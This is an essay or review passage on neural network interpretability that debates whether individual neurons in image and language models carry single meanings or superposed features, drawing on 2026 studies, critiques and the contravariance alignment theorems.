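In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition from the start. He had helped produce some of that evidence. One of his examples was a circuit in Inception v1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog units, apparently so that later units could recover it. When he re-examined the circuit, he found no later unit that used the combination.

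He blames the messy last layers of Inception v1 on its architecture. When he kept the size and training data the same but used later improvements to the design, he found 99 to 100 percent of the units in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The smaller ones had units for broader categories, such as one for many types of car. They did not pack unrelated things together, even though superposition would predict that they would.

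His preliminary figures for language models come from Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles, and estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He thinks many apparent mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron's original job extends to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

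Cammarata says that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single thing and on how far one looks into weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it could be counted as representing one thing or three. Shea's objection to the microfeatural assumption applies here, since people can find something in common among almost any set of inputs. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car unit responds to a V shape that both have. That description is better than "cat or car" only if a V shape alone activates the unit and cats photographed from an angle that hides the V do not.

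Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, supplied more systematic tests the following month. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a component called the router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, or experts. A neuron in this model has the activation

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are two lists of weights. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, so the first factor works like a gate that is nearly closed when $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is very negative. When the gate is open, the sign of the second factor decides whether the activation is positive or negative.

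Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent. A neuron therefore affects later layers mostly when it fires strongly, which is also when its activity is easiest to describe. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied. A separate model, given only the description, distinguished passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Replacing a neuron's real activations with simulated ones undid 73 percent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

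The 95 percent is less impressive than it looks because passages about Colorado are easy to tell from random ones. Telling them from passages about Utah would be a better test. The simulation is a harder test because it requires the right strength at each token. It leaves about a quarter of the recoverable damage unexplained.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are really polysemantic. One example is a neuron for Colorado that occasionally has another function, which they label "Tornado". Even here, someone looking for a connection could point to the shared ending "-ado" or to Colorado's many tornadoes.

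### From what makes a neuron fire to what it adds

They avoid part of this problem by asking what a neuron does. For each strong firing, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones it affected, and then group firings with similar causes and effects into modes. Whether the texts that trigger the firings seem alike to a human reader is secondary. Most neurons have a single mode, or one that matters far more than the others.

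Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, apply the same idea to the neuron's output. An MLP block adds to the residual stream the sum

$$\mathbf{m} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{w}_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a vector fixed by training. A neuron can therefore fire for any number of reasons, but all it can do is add more or less of one vector, or subtract it.

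One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to output "John". Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron seems about as polysemantic as one that responds to both cats and cars. An automated description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention the name.

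Shone and Dunlap interpreted the vectors with the J-lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). It measures how small changes to the residual stream affect the model's upcoming output, and averages this effect over many positions in many texts to translate a vector into the words it makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

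Some of this consistency is automatic, because a neuron always adds the same vector. The substantive finding is that the vector usually has only one reading. That finding depends on the J-lens, and Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some of the positions in the lens's average are noisy enough to corrupt it. Because the J-lens describes vectors only in words, it could also miss a second function unrelated to vocabulary.

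Results from Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) suggest that neurons are less unified. Their method, ROTATE, starts from a neuron's weights and splits the neuron into several readable "vocabulary channels" by searching for directions that strongly favour a small set of words. One of the models they used was also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two results don't strictly conflict. One can write any vector as a sum of others in countless ways, so the existence of readable parts doesn't show that the model ever uses them separately. It does mean that the number of concepts in a neuron depends partly on how one counts them.

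Focusing on how later layers use the neuron's output, rather than on what makes it fire, improves a theory of content. If the neuron represents whatever makes it fire, its content is *password cracker or evangelist*, and it can never be wrong. If its content depends on what later layers do with its output, that content is closer to *the next word is "John"*, which is wrong when the neuron fires for Luke, the author of the third Gospel. This approach also meets the requirement that content depend on use.

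The new content is also less specific. The neuron represents a name, and nothing in it distinguishes the apostle from the software. Other activity must distinguish them, since the model goes on to write different things about each. Shone and Dunlap's results on factual recall are consistent with this. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. We can then interpret individual neurons even though none of them represents the whole fact.

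Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. A trained classifier can combine many neurons, so its advantage suggests that some of the relevant information is spread across them. Some teams now care more about such comparisons than about a full inventory of a model's parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing aim of decomposing whole models and towards research that safety work can use soon.

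### Replies to the case for neurons

Tigges and colleagues' figure for how few neurons a model needs comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, counting how many neurons each model had to keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token goes through all the neurons. The table covers the four dense families.

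| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3, which makes larger models cleaner by the measure that Tigges and colleagues used. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number to examine still rises. At one second per neuron, examining those that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take more than three days.

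This is consistent with the count of 200 neurons from Arora and colleagues, because the two counts measure different things. Arora and colleagues counted the neurons needed to choose between two forms of a verb, while inneratom-ai counted those the model needs to predict the next word about as well as before. A list of neurons may fully answer a narrow question, but even a perfect list for the state of the whole model is too long to be an explanation, so we need some summary of how the active neurons vary together.

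The original figure also leaves out the shared expert in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, which processes every token and had none of its neurons removed. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. It needs 12 percent if all the neurons are ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons seemed selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on Tigges and colleagues' model, where the router depends much less on what the token is.

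A small number of active neurons is weak evidence that each has one meaning. Bricken and colleagues' models with only one active neuron at a time were as sparse as possible, yet their neurons were polysemantic. The claim that each neuron has one meaning therefore has to rest on the descriptions and modes.

Goodfire's results may depend on the texts used. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks what those texts contained and suggests trying gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and prompts with invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Prompts with invented patterns would be especially informative here. When Park and colleagues placed familiar words on an invented grid, the grid appeared in the arrangement of the activations. "Apple" still meant apple, but only the prompt defined its neighbours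 on the grid, so it is hard to see how a fixed description of any neuron could have included them.

Other critics object to the scale of the claim. In the news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes Cammarata's conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Hilton's objection is compatible with most neurons being readable, because understanding individual neurons may not be enough to understand how they work together.

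Some evidence from image models also counts against reading single units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. The principal components explained the network's behavior more completely and were easier for people to interpret. AlexNet is even older than Inception v1, so Cammarata could blame its architecture too. Still, the result shows that one can't assume reading units will work for every network.

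Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that each side is right about a different part of a transformer. She expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater, but not among the MLP neurons. Compressing features in both places would cause too much interference between them, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved. She also notes that one method for splitting MLP blocks into working parts finds fewer parts than there are neurons. If she is right, researchers should expect readable axes inside the MLP blocks and overlapping directions in the residual stream.

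### When similar networks must share their axes

Shea objected that the contents of units rarely carry over from one network to another. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that under certain conditions the units themselves must match.

Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift turns the activations of one into those of the other. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, apart from order and scale. Networks 1 and 2 are weakly but not strongly aligned.

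Their first theorem concerns two networks that are weakly aligned at two successive layers, where a unit's activation is its total input before the activation function. Between the layers, each ReLU unit introduces a bend where its total crosses zero. Suppose a unit in one network bends along the line $z_1 = 0$, while the second network has rotated axes and its unit bends along $z_1 = z_2$. Linear maps can stretch and mix the units' outputs, but they can't move a bend from one line to another. The next layers can therefore match only if the bends are in the same places, so the axes must match.

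The argument covers only units that the task uses. The inputs must fall on both sides of zero, and the unit must affect the next layer. If solving the task requires at least $m$ such units in a layer of $d$, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the axes match. For example, if the task needs 700 units in a layer of 1,000, at least 70 percent of the layer's units would have a match in the other network.

This also shows why Networks 1 and 2 are both possible. None of their activation values for the four objects is negative, so a ReLU would leave them all unchanged. With no nonlinearity affecting these values, the networks are not tied to a particular set of axes.

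According to a second theorem, if two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at their final layer, they are strongly aligned at earlier layers, except in rare special cases. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that separately trained networks, and perhaps brains, will tend to develop the same units when the task is hard enough.

How far this applies to real networks is uncertain. Real alignment is never exact, and although both theorems have approximate versions, Yamins and Nayebi have not worked out the constants that determine how close the alignment must be. They suspect that trained networks use a good share of their units, partly because larger language models keep improving, but they offer no measurements. The digit classifiers that Bertram and colleagues trained with a penalty had nearly the same similarity scores as ordinary ones, but their units were organised differently.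 This shows that the conditions can fail in practice, though it doesn't refute the theory, since recognising digits may be too easy and the match between the networks was not exact.

In transformers, the matching axes are in the MLP blocks and attention heads, not in the residual stream. This agrees with Linsefors's view of where to expect readable axes, and with the factor of 100 that Arora and colleagues gained by measuring activity before it returns to the residual stream.

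Shared axes don't guarantee a high similarity score. Suppose we replace Network 1's second unit with sixteen copies and divide its outgoing weight among them so that the output stays the same. Cat and dog are now 4 apart instead of 1, as far apart as cat and car. The network has the same axes, but representational similarity analysis (RSA) no longer shows that it groups the objects by kind. Yamins and Nayebi show that RSA and centred kernel alignment (CKA) are sensitive to such duplicates, and propose removing them before comparing networks.

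If the theory holds for large models, units would have counterparts in other networks, which would resolve Shea's objection about transfer. We still might not be able to describe those units, since two networks could share a unit that nobody understands.

### One layer read both ways

Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond most to edges at a particular orientation, and so do units in the early layers of image classifiers. Yamins and Nayebi treat these as a standard example of privileged axes. Consider four such units, which prefer edges at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Their response to an edge at angle $\theta$ is

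$$r_i(\theta) = 1 + \cos 2(\theta - \theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the unit's preferred angle. An edge at 0 degrees gives (2, 1, 0, 1) and an edge at 45 degrees gives (1, 2, 1, 0). Each unit is as readable as one could wish.

The four units together also have a similarity structure. The distance between the vectors for any two edges is $2.83\,|\sin(\theta-\theta')|$, so the vectors form a ring on which similar angles are close together. An edge at 22.5 degrees gives (1.71, 1.71, 0.29, 0.29). The pattern across the units represents this angle, since no single unit stands for 22.5 degrees and the first unit also gives 1.71 for an edge that leans equally far the other way.

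In this layer, the ring adds no information, because we can work out the angle from the four readable values, as a defender of single units could point out. But we need the ring to explain what this layer has in common with others, because no unit in one layer has to match any unit in another. A layer whose units prefer 10, 55, 100 and 145 degrees has exactly the same ring, and one with eight evenly spaced units has a larger ring of the same shape.

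Now suppose the second unit is stuck at 2. An edge at 0 degrees produces (2, 2, 0, 1) instead of (2, 1, 0, 1), and the nearest point on the ring is the one for an edge at about 13 degrees. If the next layer uses the nearest point to determine the edge's angle, the network will treat a level edge as slightly tilted. We need to refer to the unit to explain why the mistake happened and how to repair it, and to the ring to explain why the mistake was about 13 degrees.

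The two approaches mostly answer different questions, and here each would be incomplete without the other. They compete when someone claims that content belongs only to units or only to the arrangement. The orientation layer is evidence against the first claim because no single unit represents the angle. It is less direct evidence against the second. If the next layer detects edges near 45 degrees using input from only the second unit, that unit has its own content, and most of the ring makes no difference to how the network uses that content.
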